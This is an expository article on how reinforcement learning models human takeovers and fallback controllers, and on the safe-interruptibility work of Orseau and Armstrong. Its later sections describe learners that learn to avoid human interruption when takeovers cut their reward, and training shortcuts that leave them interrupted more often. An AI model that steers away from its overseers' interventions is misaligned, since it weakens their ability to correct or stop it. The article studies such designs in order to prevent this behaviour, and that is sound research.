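# Human override and fallback controllers in reinforcement learning: modelling who is in control

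## Reinforcement learning and the assumption that the agent's action is carried out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the results of its own actions. The program observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number measuring how well things went. Over many repetitions, it shifts its behaviour towards whatever has brought more reward. It is used in board games, robots and the cooling plant of large buildings.

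Textbooks call the learning program the *agent*, but *learner* is a handier name when others also act, as they often do in working installations. A human operator can take the controls, or a fallback controller can act in situations where nobody yet trusts the learner. A fallback controller is a simpler controller that engineers designed beforehand. Operators and fallback controllers are both external controllers, meaning that they act in the learner's place. An override is any event in which the machinery receives a different action from the one the learner chose. The basic theory of reinforcement learning does not account for overrides.

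### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the learner is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It then receives a reward, on average $R(s,a)$, and moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

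Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, illustrate the model with an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. A state records facts such as where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and how tidy the laboratory is. Actions can fail, so an attempt to move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%. The state can also change through what Boutilier and colleagues call exogenous events, which happen regardless of what the robot does. For example, mail arrives, someone asks for coffee or the laboratory gets messier. The transition probabilities account for both these events and the robot's failed actions.

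The *Markov* assumption is that once you know the present state, the past adds nothing to your prediction of the next one. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. If a robot's battery is running down and the state leaves out the battery level, the history of the robot's movements helps predict the next state, so the description is no longer Markov.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The learner seeks a policy that maximizes the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

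The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect if you start in $s$ and follow $\pi$ from then on. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return to expect if you first take action $a$ in $s$, whatever $\pi$ recommends there, and follow $\pi$ afterwards. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of its successors. For action values it reads

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

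In words: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads, averaged over the states that may follow and over the actions the policy may take there. The best possible action values, $Q^*$, obey a close relative of this equation in which a maximum replaces the average over the policy's actions:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{b} Q^*(s',b).$$

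Anyone who has $Q^*$ has an optimal policy too: in each state, take an action with the highest value. (Such an action is called greedy.)

### Q-learning and Sarsa

With known transition probabilities and rewards, a computer can solve these equations directly. A reinforcement learner has neither and must work from experience, one step at a time. Two classic algorithms do this by keeping a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and nudging one entry after every step. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, set them side by side. Both replace the old entry with a weighted average of itself and a target $y_t$:

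$$Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,y_t.$$

Q-learning uses the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{t+1},b)$$

and Sarsa uses

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The two rules differ in a single term. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, and Sarsa values it by the action $a_{t+1}$ that actually follows. (Sarsa takes its name from the five things it needs: state, action, reward, state, action.)

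Suppose a step earns a reward of $-1$ and leads to a state with two actions, whose current values in the table are 10 and 4, and let $\gamma$ be 0.9. If the learner then takes the better action, both algorithms use the target $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. If it takes the worse one, Q-learning still uses 8, while Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, which lowers the earlier step's target to $-1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2.6$.

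*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines on-policy methods as those that evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data, and off-policy methods as those that learn about one policy from data generated by another. Sarsa is on-policy and Q-learning is off-policy. Singh and colleagues describe off-policy methods as able to update on "hypothetical actions", meaning actions nobody took. In principle, a Q-learner can therefore learn from another agent's experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the logs of an existing control system that does no learning as a possible source of data.

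### Exploration

A learner must explore, sometimes taking an action its table rates as worse, because the table may be wrong. An action that looked bad on its first trial may have been unlucky, and a learner that always takes the greedy action never tests it again. The simplest exploration scheme, $\varepsilon$-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise.

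Q-learning and Sarsa also treat exploration differently. In a well-known teaching example, the learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and occasionally steps off when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge because its values account for the effects of its own random steps. In a smaller example from Singh and colleagues, with three states and two actions, exploration changes which action is best in one state, even though the environment stays the same. Without exploration, one action is slightly better, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the other is slightly better, at 58.8 against 58.6.

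Q-learning and Sarsa therefore converge to $Q^*$ under different conditions. For Q-learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual ones: a finite, discounted MDP, a table with one entry per state and action, suitable step sizes and sufficient exploration, meaning that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. It does not otherwise matter how the actions came about. Sarsa needs a further condition on how the learner explores. Singh and colleagues proved that it converges to $Q^*$ if exploration never stops but fades away, so that the learner acts greedily in the limit. They call this condition GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". One way to meet it is to explore in state $s$ with probability $c/n_t(s)$, where $n_t(s)$ is the number of visits to that state so far and $c$ lies between 0 and 1.

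A learner can fade out its own exploration on schedule. It has no such hold over an operator who keeps stepping in.

### When the action does not arrive

In both update rules, $a_t$ has so far stood for both the action the learner picked and the action the environment received. Boutilier and colleagues openly assume that these are the same, writing that an agent "has control over what actions are taken and when", though it may not control the effects. In the office robot example, mail can arrive while the robot is working, but no exogenous event changes "fetch coffee" into "tidy the laboratory" before the robot carries it out.

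Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put the assumption into symbols. If $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$, then an ordinary MDP is the special case

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \pi(a \mid s).$$

The right-hand side is the chosen policy, which is what the learner would do, and the left-hand side is the executed policy, which is what happens after any overrides. Textbook reinforcement learning uses one word for both because it assumes they are equal.

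*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which the action carried out often differed from the one the agent chose. Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water from a central plant. A rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations (SOO), decides which machines in the plant run and at what settings. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane put an agent alongside the SOO at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The task looks straightforward to model as an MDP. Every five minutes the agent received about 50 measurements and returned 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

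The learner's choices for those 12 settings did not always reach the equipment. By default the SOO ran the plant, and the learner's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Control then reverted to the SOO automatically if the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The learner sometimes failed to produce one because it was subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, and these could conflict and leave no permissible action. The research team or Trane could also remove the learner by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the learner could resume.

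While the learner was in control, the building management system still ran safety checks and could change an action before passing it on. The plant also ignored any settings that did not apply in its current operating mode. For a fair comparison, the SOO ran the plant every other day.

The learner still used less energy than the SOO in hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, over three months at each. To keep one controller's effects out of the other's results, the team excluded the two hours of data after each handover from the analysis. This is a sensible way to compare the controllers, but it doesn't address how the learner should account for changes of control.

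Luo and colleagues handled part of this problem by treating the management system, including its safety checks, as part of the environment. The "action" is then whatever the learner recommends, and any change made to it before it reaches the equipment is part of the building's response. This is sound as long as the change depends only on the current state and the recommendation. That condition fails if an engineer intervenes out of unease, which depends on more than those two things, or if somebody turned off a switch yesterday and the modeller has not included its position in the state.

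The SOO's data raise a different difficulty. An off-policy learner ought to welcome them, and there was roughly ten times as much of them as of the learner's own. The team ended up training on the learner's data alone. The SOO follows fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its logs, and models that trained on them tended to ignore the actions and predict from the state. That is the exploration condition failing in a real building. (Luo and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why discarding the data helped. They could not run two versions side by side for long enough to test it.)

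The trial's learner used the average power the plant drew over the 15 minutes after an action as the target for that action, rather than using Q-learning or Sarsa. Like Sarsa's target, this average depends on who acts in the meantime. Because each step lasts five minutes, a takeover can affect the targets of only the last few actions before it, so the effect is probably small here. A learner that looks a day ahead would be affected more.

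The same arrangement exists beyond these two buildings. The technology site 9to5Google reported in 2018 that Google's earlier system for cooling its data centres let operators leave AI control at any time and return to the on-site rules. *From Data to Valves*, a November 2026 paper on a learned controller for chilled-water valves, describes real deployments as still few and keeps its own controller inside what it calls a structural safety envelope.

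### Four questions for any model of override

"Override" can refer to quite different events, even within one cooling plant. Modellers have to specify which of these events their model describes, and they can tell them apart by asking four questions.

In the trial, control switched sometimes by a person's decision, sometimes by an automatic rule and sometimes on a scheduled date. The learner can't influence scheduled switches. But if a rule removes it for breaking a constraint, the learner's behaviour affects how long it stays in control, and therefore how much reward it can collect.

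Overrides differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they replace. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an interface that can replace individual actions. The interface is a function $f: S \times A \to A$ that takes the last state and the chosen action and returns the action to execute. If the chosen action breaks a constraint, the interface can substitute a default action or search for a permitted action as close as possible to the original. A takeover by the SOO replaces a stretch of behaviour, during which the learner's choices have no effect. An emergency stop that ends a robot's run replaces everything the learner would have done afterwards.

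Overrides differ in how long they last. A safety check on one recommendation lasts a single five-minute step, and scheduled SOO control lasts a day. A manual removal lasts until someone at Trane switches control back to the learner, which might be in an hour or next week. A model that leaves out this handback cannot estimate the value of the moment of takeover, because that value depends on what follows.

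During an override, the learner may receive a signal showing who is in control, a record of the action the equipment received, or neither. If it receives neither, it may request water at 44°F and sometimes get 42°F because the SOO is running the plant. The plant then appears to respond at random, but if it did not carry out the last request, it probably won't carry out the next one either. Past steps therefore help predict the next one beyond what the current observation provides, which violates the Markov assumption.

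## Writing "who is in control" into the state

When hidden changes of control break the Markov assumption, the most direct fix is to include who is in control in the state. The state becomes a pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ describes the machinery and the control state $c$ is $L$ when the learner acts and $E$ when the external controller does. In the cooling plant, 44°F water with the learner in control and 44°F water with the SOO in control are then different states, and what happens next differs between them.

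Other models of shared control use the same approach. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) describes "competence-aware systems", which pair each state of a robot's task with a level of autonomy. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) use a control state with two values, human and autonomous agent, and its own transition rules. Control passes from the human to the agent only if both agree. While the agent is in control, a human who tries to take over without its agreement succeeds only with some probability, for example because the interface is slow.

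Here, control switches between the two sides with fixed probabilities, and only the learner makes decisions. In *Flip-Team*, covered later, both sides also choose when to switch, which is a harder problem.

### The two Bellman equations

In a learner state there is a choice of action, so the optimal value has the usual maximum:

$$V(s,L) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',c'} P(s',c' \mid s,L,a)\, V(s',c') \Big].$$

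In an external state the learner has no choice, and the maximum disappears:

$$V(s,E) = R_E(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',c'} P_E(s',c' \mid s)\, V(s',c').$$

Here $R_E(s)$ is the average reward for the external controller's action in $s$, and $P_E$ gives the probabilities of what happens next, including a handback. While the external controller is in control, the process is a Markov chain, moving from state to state with fixed probabilities and with no decisions for the agent to make.

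The next control state, $c'$, appears in both sums and couples the equations. The value of a learner state depends on how much a takeover would reduce the return, and the value of an external state depends on the return the learner would get after a handback.

Standard MDP theory can already model a controller that must act in certain states. Boutilier and colleagues allow the set of available actions to differ from state to state, so a state may have just one. Kartašev and Ögren (2023), in *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees*, build an existing controller into an MDP by deleting every action except the one it would take in the states where it must act. Solving this smaller problem gives the best policy that leaves the controller unchanged.

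Q-learning and Sarsa both work on the pairs of state and controller. In an external state, the best action and the next action are the same, so the two rules make the same update. The enlarged model also removes Sarsa's difficulty with an operator who keeps stepping in, because the operator's actions are now part of the environment and only the learner's own exploration has to fade. The learner must still get control back often enough to keep trying its actions.

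The learner then finds the best policy given the takeovers. If takeovers reduce its return, it learns to avoid them, which some designers will not want.

### A choice between fast and slow

A small example shows how much the second equation matters. Suppose the machinery has only one state, so that nothing changes except who is in control. When the learner is in control, it can run the machinery fast, which earns 2 per step and leads to a takeover with probability 0.2, or slow, which earns 1 per step and never leads to a takeover. Under external control, the reward is 0 and handback occurs with probability 0.25 at each step. The discount factor is 0.9.

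Running slow forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. For running fast whenever possible, the two equations are

$$V_L = 2 + 0.9\,(0.8\,V_L + 0.2\,V_E), \qquad V_E = 0 + 0.9\,(0.25\,V_L + 0.75\,V_E).$$

The equation for $V_E$ gives $V_E \approx 0.692\,V_L$, so the value at the moment of takeover is about 69% of the value with the learner in control. Substituting this into the other equation gives $V_L \approx 12.9$, so fast is better.

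Now suppose the modeller codes the takeover as the end of the run, sending the process to an absorbing state (one it never leaves) with no further reward. Then $V_E = 0$, fast is worth $2/(1-0.72) \approx 7.1$, and slow is the better choice. If the modeller ignores takeovers, fast appears to earn 2 per step forever, for a value of 20.

| How the model treats a takeover | Always fast | Always slow | Better choice |
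|---|---|---|---|
| External state, handback probability 0.25 | 12.9 | 10 | fast |
| External state, handback probability 0.05 | 8.9 | 10 | slow |
| End of the run | 7.1 | 10 | slow |
| Ignored | 20 | 10 | fast |

Except in the row with the slower handback, the machine and the operator are exactly the same throughout. The coding decides the policy.

Both faulty codings are easy to produce by accident. Training programs commonly have a flag that marks a run as finished and sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. A programmer who stops recording at takeover and sets this flag has coded the takeover as the end of the run, which is correct if the run does end there. Deleting the external steps from the log and joining the remaining steps ignores the takeovers, since each one then looks like an ordinary step from one learner state to the next.

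Ignoring takeovers happens to give the right choice when the handback probability is 0.25, though it overestimates the value by about 55%. It gives the wrong choice at 0.05, where running fast is actually worth 8.9. The two policies break even at a handback probability of about 0.089, or an average takeover of about 11 steps. So to decide whether the learner should run fast, a modeller has to find out how quickly operators give control back.

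The result also depends on the reward during external control. I set it to 0, but a cooling plant keeps cooling while the SOO runs it. If the reward were 1 per step instead, fast would be worth 14.5 even with a handback probability of 0.05.

### Collapsing a takeover into a single step

Since the learner makes no decisions during a takeover, a model can skip the external states and jump from takeover to handback. The jump takes a random number of steps, so the model is a semi-Markov decision process, a generalization of the MDP in which actions may last for different lengths of time.

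Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) give the standard account in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They define an *option* as a course of action with three parts: a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. They prove that an MDP in which the agent chooses only among a fixed set of options, and follows each one until it ends, is a semi-Markov decision process. A period of external control fits the definition because it starts at takeover, follows the external controller's policy and stops at handback. In an external state, it is the only option available.

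If the takeover begins in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, its value is

$$V(s,E) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k\big] + \sum_{s'} D(s,s')\,V(s',L),$$

$$D(s,s') = \sum_{k} \gamma^k \Pr(\text{handback in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps}).$$

The modeller therefore needs to know the reward earned during the takeover, its duration, and the state at handback. The duration and the state need a joint distribution, because a long takeover may leave the machinery in a different condition from a short one.

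The average length of a takeover is not enough to determine which action is better. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), a human who takes over keeps control for a fixed number of steps. If every takeover in the fast/slow example lasts exactly 10 steps, $D$ is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, fast is worth 9.2, and slow is the better action. If the handback probability is instead 0.1 per step, takeovers still last 10 steps on average, but $D$ is about 0.47, fast is worth 10.3, and fast is the better action. $D$ is higher in this case because the many short takeovers lose little to discounting and outweigh the few long ones.

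When the transition probabilities are known, $D$ can be found by solving a set of linear equations. *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013) sets up one system for each state in which a fixed local policy can end, and one more for the reward. The example needs only one equation, $D = 0.9\,(0.25 + 0.75D)$, which gives the 0.692 found above.

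A learner without those probabilities can keep two running totals instead. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, describe the method. After each choice, the learner sets a reward total $\rho$ to 0 and a discount total $g$ to 1. At every step, whoever is in control, it adds $g$ times the reward to $\rho$ and then multiplies $g$ by $\gamma$. When it next has a choice, in state $s'$, it updates the earlier one:

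$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\rho + g \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose the learner runs fast, loses control for three steps and gets it back, and its table gives the learner state a value of 10. Then $\rho = 2$, $g = 0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, and the target is about 8.6. If the program had marked the takeover as the end of the run, the target would be 2. If it had deleted the external steps from the log, the target would be 11.

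Parr and Russell had a different use in mind. Their agent follows a partly written program and makes its own decisions only at the points the programmer left open. They pair the state of the environment with the state of the program, much as one pairs $s$ with $c$, and prove that removing every pair with a single permitted action leaves an equivalent semi-Markov process. Their learning rule converges to the best choices at the points that remain, given suitable exploration and step sizes. In a maze with about 3,600 states, it needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that ordinary Q-learning took 9,000,000 to reach. (Much of that gain comes from the knowledge that the programmer put into the program.)

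Robotics researchers still use this construction. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a high-level agent picks one of several execution modes for a robot, lets that mode run for as many steps as it takes, and then picks again. Human takeover remains an external safety override, rather than one of the modes, and ends whichever mode is running. A model of the modes alone therefore does not give the value of what the human does next.

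### Values at the switching boundary

Designers often don't want to train the learner on the whole problem. The learner may act only in its own region of the state space and hand over to another controller at the edge. Kartašev and Ögren show that it can still learn the right behaviour there if it receives a reward for crossing the edge equal to the value of the state where the other controller starts.

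Their introductory example has two rooms joined by two doors. A robot in the lower half of the first room reaches the lower door soonest, but its target in the second room is 11 steps from that door and only 2 from the upper one. A controller that learns only to leave the first room as fast as possible picks the lower door, which makes the whole trip longer than necessary.

The remedy is to end the learner's run at the boundary and add $\gamma v(s')$ to the reward for the last step, where $v(s')$ is the next controller's value in the state $s'$ where it takes over. In the full problem, a step across the boundary contributes $r + \gamma v(s')$ to the Bellman equation. In the shortened problem, the state beyond the boundary is absorbing and has value zero, but the reward for the step is $r + \gamma v(s')$. The contributions are equal, so the same actions are optimal in both problems.

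The next controller can be a fixed one. Kartašev and Ögren trained a learner to move a simulated ball to a box, then had a deliberately mediocre hand-written controller use the ball to push the box to a goal. When the learner was rewarded for reaching the box quickly, the pair succeeded in only 39.6% of 10,000 runs, because the ball arrived too fast for the hand-written controller to handle. When the learner's reward was instead the hand-written controller's estimated value at the boundary, the pair succeeded in 96.7% of runs, though successful runs took longer (an average of 276 steps, up from 238). With a learned pushing controller, the gain was smaller, from 95.2% to 99.9%.

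The theorem assumes that the best policy crosses the boundary once and does not return. A takeover followed by a handback breaks this assumption. So do newer robot systems such as the one in *Generalists Act, Specialists Intervene* (2026), where specialist controllers can take, give up and retake control within one task. The value beyond the boundary then depends on the policy the learner follows after it regains control, and it is still learning that policy.

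The usual solution is to iterate between regions. Parr (2013), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, describes a scheme by Dean and Lin that solves each region while holding the values outside it fixed, passes the new values to the neighbouring regions, and repeats. It converges to the optimal policy as long as it keeps returning to every region.

In the fast/slow example, if the external state starts with a value of 0, the learner's best policy is slow, worth 10. This is the same mistake as coding the takeover as the end of the run. A learner state worth 10 makes the external state worth 6.9, and with that value at the boundary, fast is worth 11.6. The value of fast rises to 12.3 and then 12.6 in the next two rounds, and converges to 12.9. A designer who stopped after the first round would have deployed slow, which is the wrong policy.

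Parr proposes preparing a set of policies for each region in advance, so that one of them is nearly optimal whatever the values outside the region turn out to be. If each set always contains a policy whose values satisfy the Bellman equation to within $\varepsilon$, the best combination is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal overall. In the example, two policies are enough: slow if the external state is worth less than about 4.4, and fast if it is worth more.

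### When control can stay out of the state

Some overrides need no control state. The modeller can include a one-step safety check, like the cooling plant's, in the transition probabilities, along with other outside events.

Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, identify a limit to this. They draw on supervisory control, a branch of engineering in which a supervisor can forbid some events but not others, called *uncontrollable* events, such as breakdowns. Folding uncontrollable events into probabilities works when the aim is to do well on average, but fails when a safety rule concerns the order of events, because the probabilities no longer show which event occurred.

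In their example, one robot carries items to a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot takes them away. The first robot must deliver each item within five steps of picking it up. Picking one up while the buffer is full is risky even when the second robot is about to empty it, because if the second robot breaks down at that moment, the first can no longer be sure of delivering in time.

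A supervisor can enforce exactly a given set of permitted sequences only if no uncontrollable event can turn the beginning of a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. In symbols, the condition is $\overline{K}\Sigma_u \cap L(M) \subseteq \overline{K}$, where $\overline{K}$ contains the permitted sequences and all their beginnings, $\Sigma_u$ contains the uncontrollable events, and $L(M)$ contains every sequence that can occur in the system. If the condition fails, the designer has to tighten the rule, in this case by forbidding the first robot to pick anything up unless the buffer is empty. For a learner, a takeover is an uncontrollable event. A rule that the learner must close a valve within five steps of opening it fails the condition if an operator can take over before the valve is closed and leave it open.

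Another approach puts a program between the learner and the environment and leaves the learner's algorithm unchanged. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call this a protocol program. It can change the actions going out and the states and rewards coming back, and it works with any learner because it treats the learner as a black box. To keep a learner out of lava in a grid world, for instance, the program blocks the fatal move, reports that the learner is still where it was, and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The learner receives no sign that a human was involved and doesn't need one, because a move that always fails and always brings a penalty is consistent with the Markov property.

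Abel and colleagues tested this on a simple ball-catching game in which moving the paddle too fast counted as a catastrophe, with a program standing in for the human. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected learner had almost caught up with a protected one, but its total return over that period was about five times worse.

They also give a guarantee for a human whose estimates of the action values are off by at most $\beta$. If the program blocks every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate, it never blocks an optimal action, and every action it allows is at most $4\beta$ worse than optimal. They state this bound for the learner's overall value, but the proof bounds only the loss from a single action. In a world with one state and two actions whose rewards differ by $4\beta$, the program may allow both, and a learner that always picks the worse one loses $4\beta$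 at every step, for a discounted total of $40\beta$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

Longer takeovers are harder to hide in such a program. If the program calls the learner again only at handback, the learner receives the whole takeover as one ordinary step, and in the fast/slow example it would value fast at 20. The program can avoid this by passing on every external step with a label showing who was in control, which is the control state.

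### When the pair is still not enough

The pair $(s,c)$ is Markov only if the chances of takeover and handback depend on nothing else, which is rarely true of people. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. Using a separately trained policy to judge the robot's current action, they found that it was about equally good whether or not the person intervened. Interventions depended instead on the recent past, with people stepping in when the robot had stopped making progress.

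Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model the probability of intervention as one number if the value of the state has risen by less than some threshold over the last $k$ steps, and another if it has risen by more. To check this model, they used it to simulate humans and ranked six learning algorithms with them. The ranking matched the one they got with real people. The study had only eight people and three tasks, but the finding is enough to show that a takeover probability that depends only on $(s,L)$ can be wrong.

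Boutilier and colleagues point out that a process that depends on its last $k$ states, for some fixed $k$, can in principle be made Markov again by including all of them in the state. But this makes the state space much larger. With 100 states and a memory of five earlier steps, there are up to $100^6$, or a trillion, combinations.

Memory that lasts only for the length of a takeover does less harm, provided that the model collapses the takeover into one step. Sutton and colleagues let an option depend on everything that has happened since it began, but on nothing earlier. Suppose that each takeover in the fast/slow example is handled by one of two operators, chosen at random, with handback probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05. The external state is no longer Markov, because a takeover that has lasted ten steps is probably being handled by the slower operator. The collapsed model still works, with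 $D$ equal to the average of the two operators' values, and gives fast a value of 10.5.

A modeller who keeps the external state and fits a single handback probability to the logs wrongly chooses slow. Takeovers last 12 steps on average, so the logs contain one handback per 12 external steps, and the fitted probability is 0.083. At that probability, fast is worth 9.9, which is less than slow. A Q-learner makes the same error if it updates its table at every external step, but not if it keeps Parr and Russell's running totals.

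Collapsing no longer helps if the memory persists after the handback. If the two operators work whole shifts, the learner should run fast during one shift and slow during the other, so the state has to include who is on duty. Moods and private rules of thumb are harder to include because nobody records them. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) models the operator's level of attention as a small Markov process, but a learner that cannot observe such a variable has to infer it from how recent takeovers went. In the example, a learner that runs slow to be safe never sees another takeover, so it gets no evidence that the quicker operator is back on shift.

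## Interruptions that the learner should not learn from

A learner whose model includes takeovers will avoid them if they reduce its reward. Some operators instead want to step in when they have to and have the learner continue afterwards as if nothing had happened. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out which learning algorithms allow this and under what conditions.

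Their example is a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. The outdoor job pays more because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. On average a trip now earns 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. (This compares whole jobs. If going out and carrying a box took a time step each, a trip would earn only 0.5 per step in dry weather too, and the robot would have no reason to go out in the first place.)

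The robot's calculation is correct, since including the takeovers in the state and solving the two Bellman equations gives the same policy. But the owner still wants the outdoor boxes, and the person who carried the robot in did not want to change its job. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to treating the intervention as part of the task.

### Changing the policy instead of the environment

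Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy and to leave the environment unchanged. The record then looks as if the robot had decided by itself to go indoors.

An *interruption scheme* has three parts. The initiation function $I(s)$ gives the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, perhaps because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or because an operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ is what the agent does during the interruption, such as stepping back or standing still. The number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. Together they turn the chosen policy $\pi$ into an executed policy, the *interruptible policy*:

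$$INT_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

Orseau and Armstrong make $\theta$ part of the agent. It is the probability that a press of the button works, regardless of how often anyone presses it. If $\theta$ is 0.9, one press in ten does nothing, on average.

The formula covers only interruptions that the agent could have carried out itself, because $\pi^{INT}$ picks from the agent's own actions. The warehouse robot therefore needs an action like "shut down and return inside", and its log has to record that action whenever a person carries the robot in. If the log records "carry a box" followed by a reward of 0, even a Q-learner will average the wet trips with the dry ones and estimate 0.5 again. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction between overriding an agent's action and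 holding the agent in place.

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a different remedy for cases where a person physically removes the robot. Pressing the button connects the robot's sensors and motors to a simulation, where the learner continues its task and earns reward while a person moves the real machine. After the interruption, a frozen copy of the policy drives the real machine until it reaches a state with the highest reward the learner has ever received, and only then does the learner resume control. In their grid world, an agent earns 9,967 points in a run without interruptions and 5,655 if a simulated human starts interrupting it after training. The simulation has to keep the learner from experiencing that loss. It also has to match the real task closely, because the learner would gain by getting itself interrupted if the simulated version were easier.

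A simpler idea is to discard every training run that contains an interruption. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample. With a discount factor of 0.9, one action is worth 0.45 and another 0.3. The second action sometimes leads to a poor state where the operator always interrupts. Discarding the interrupted runs leaves only those that avoided this state, so the second action appears to be worth 0.6. The learner then prefers the second action and is interrupted more often than before.

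### What counts as safely interruptible

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the aim simply: whatever interruptions the agent has been through, it should act as though there will never be another. The formal definition turns this into a test. Run the learner with interruptions up to time $t$, and call the resulting history $h_t$. From that point, compare two futures without any interruptions, one under the best policy and one under the learner's chosen policy. The learner passes if the gap between them vanishes:

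$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \big] = 0.$$

A learner is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of values $\theta_t$ tending to 1 for which the learner passes. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time tend to zero. This allows agents that never stop exploring but explore less and less often.

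The two conditions on $\theta$ are in tension. Suppose an operator interrupts every time the learner enters some state. With $\theta = 1$, the learner never tries its own actions there, and its estimates for them keep their initial values. Some interruptions must therefore fail during learning. But the operator wants interruptions to work, so $\theta$ must approach 1.

Orseau and Armstrong show that both can hold if the learner explores with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$-th visit to a state and $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. Even if the operator tries to interrupt every visit, the learner still takes each action with probability at least a constant times $1/n$. The sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ is infinite, so the learner never stops trying any action.

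With $c' = 1$, the button fails 10% of the time after 100 visits to a state and 1% of the time after 10,000. A second schedule, $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$, depends on time instead of the number of visits and reduces the failure rate much more slowly. The button still fails 7% of the time after a million steps, and reaching 1% takes about $10^{43}$ steps.

The formulas for the schedule are explicit, so Riedl and Harrison's objection that designers have to find it by trial and error isn't quite fair. But the formulas only guarantee what happens in the limit, and they don't help a designer decide how many failed button presses are acceptable for a particular machine.

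Some machines can learn what they need even if the interruption button never fails. If the warehouse robot's state leaves out the weather, the robot is interrupted half the time in the state "outside", and the dry trips provide all the experience it needs. $\theta$ can therefore be 1 from the start. If the state includes the weather, "outside in the rain" calls for an interruption every time. The proof then requires the button to fail occasionally in that state, leaving the robot out in the rain.

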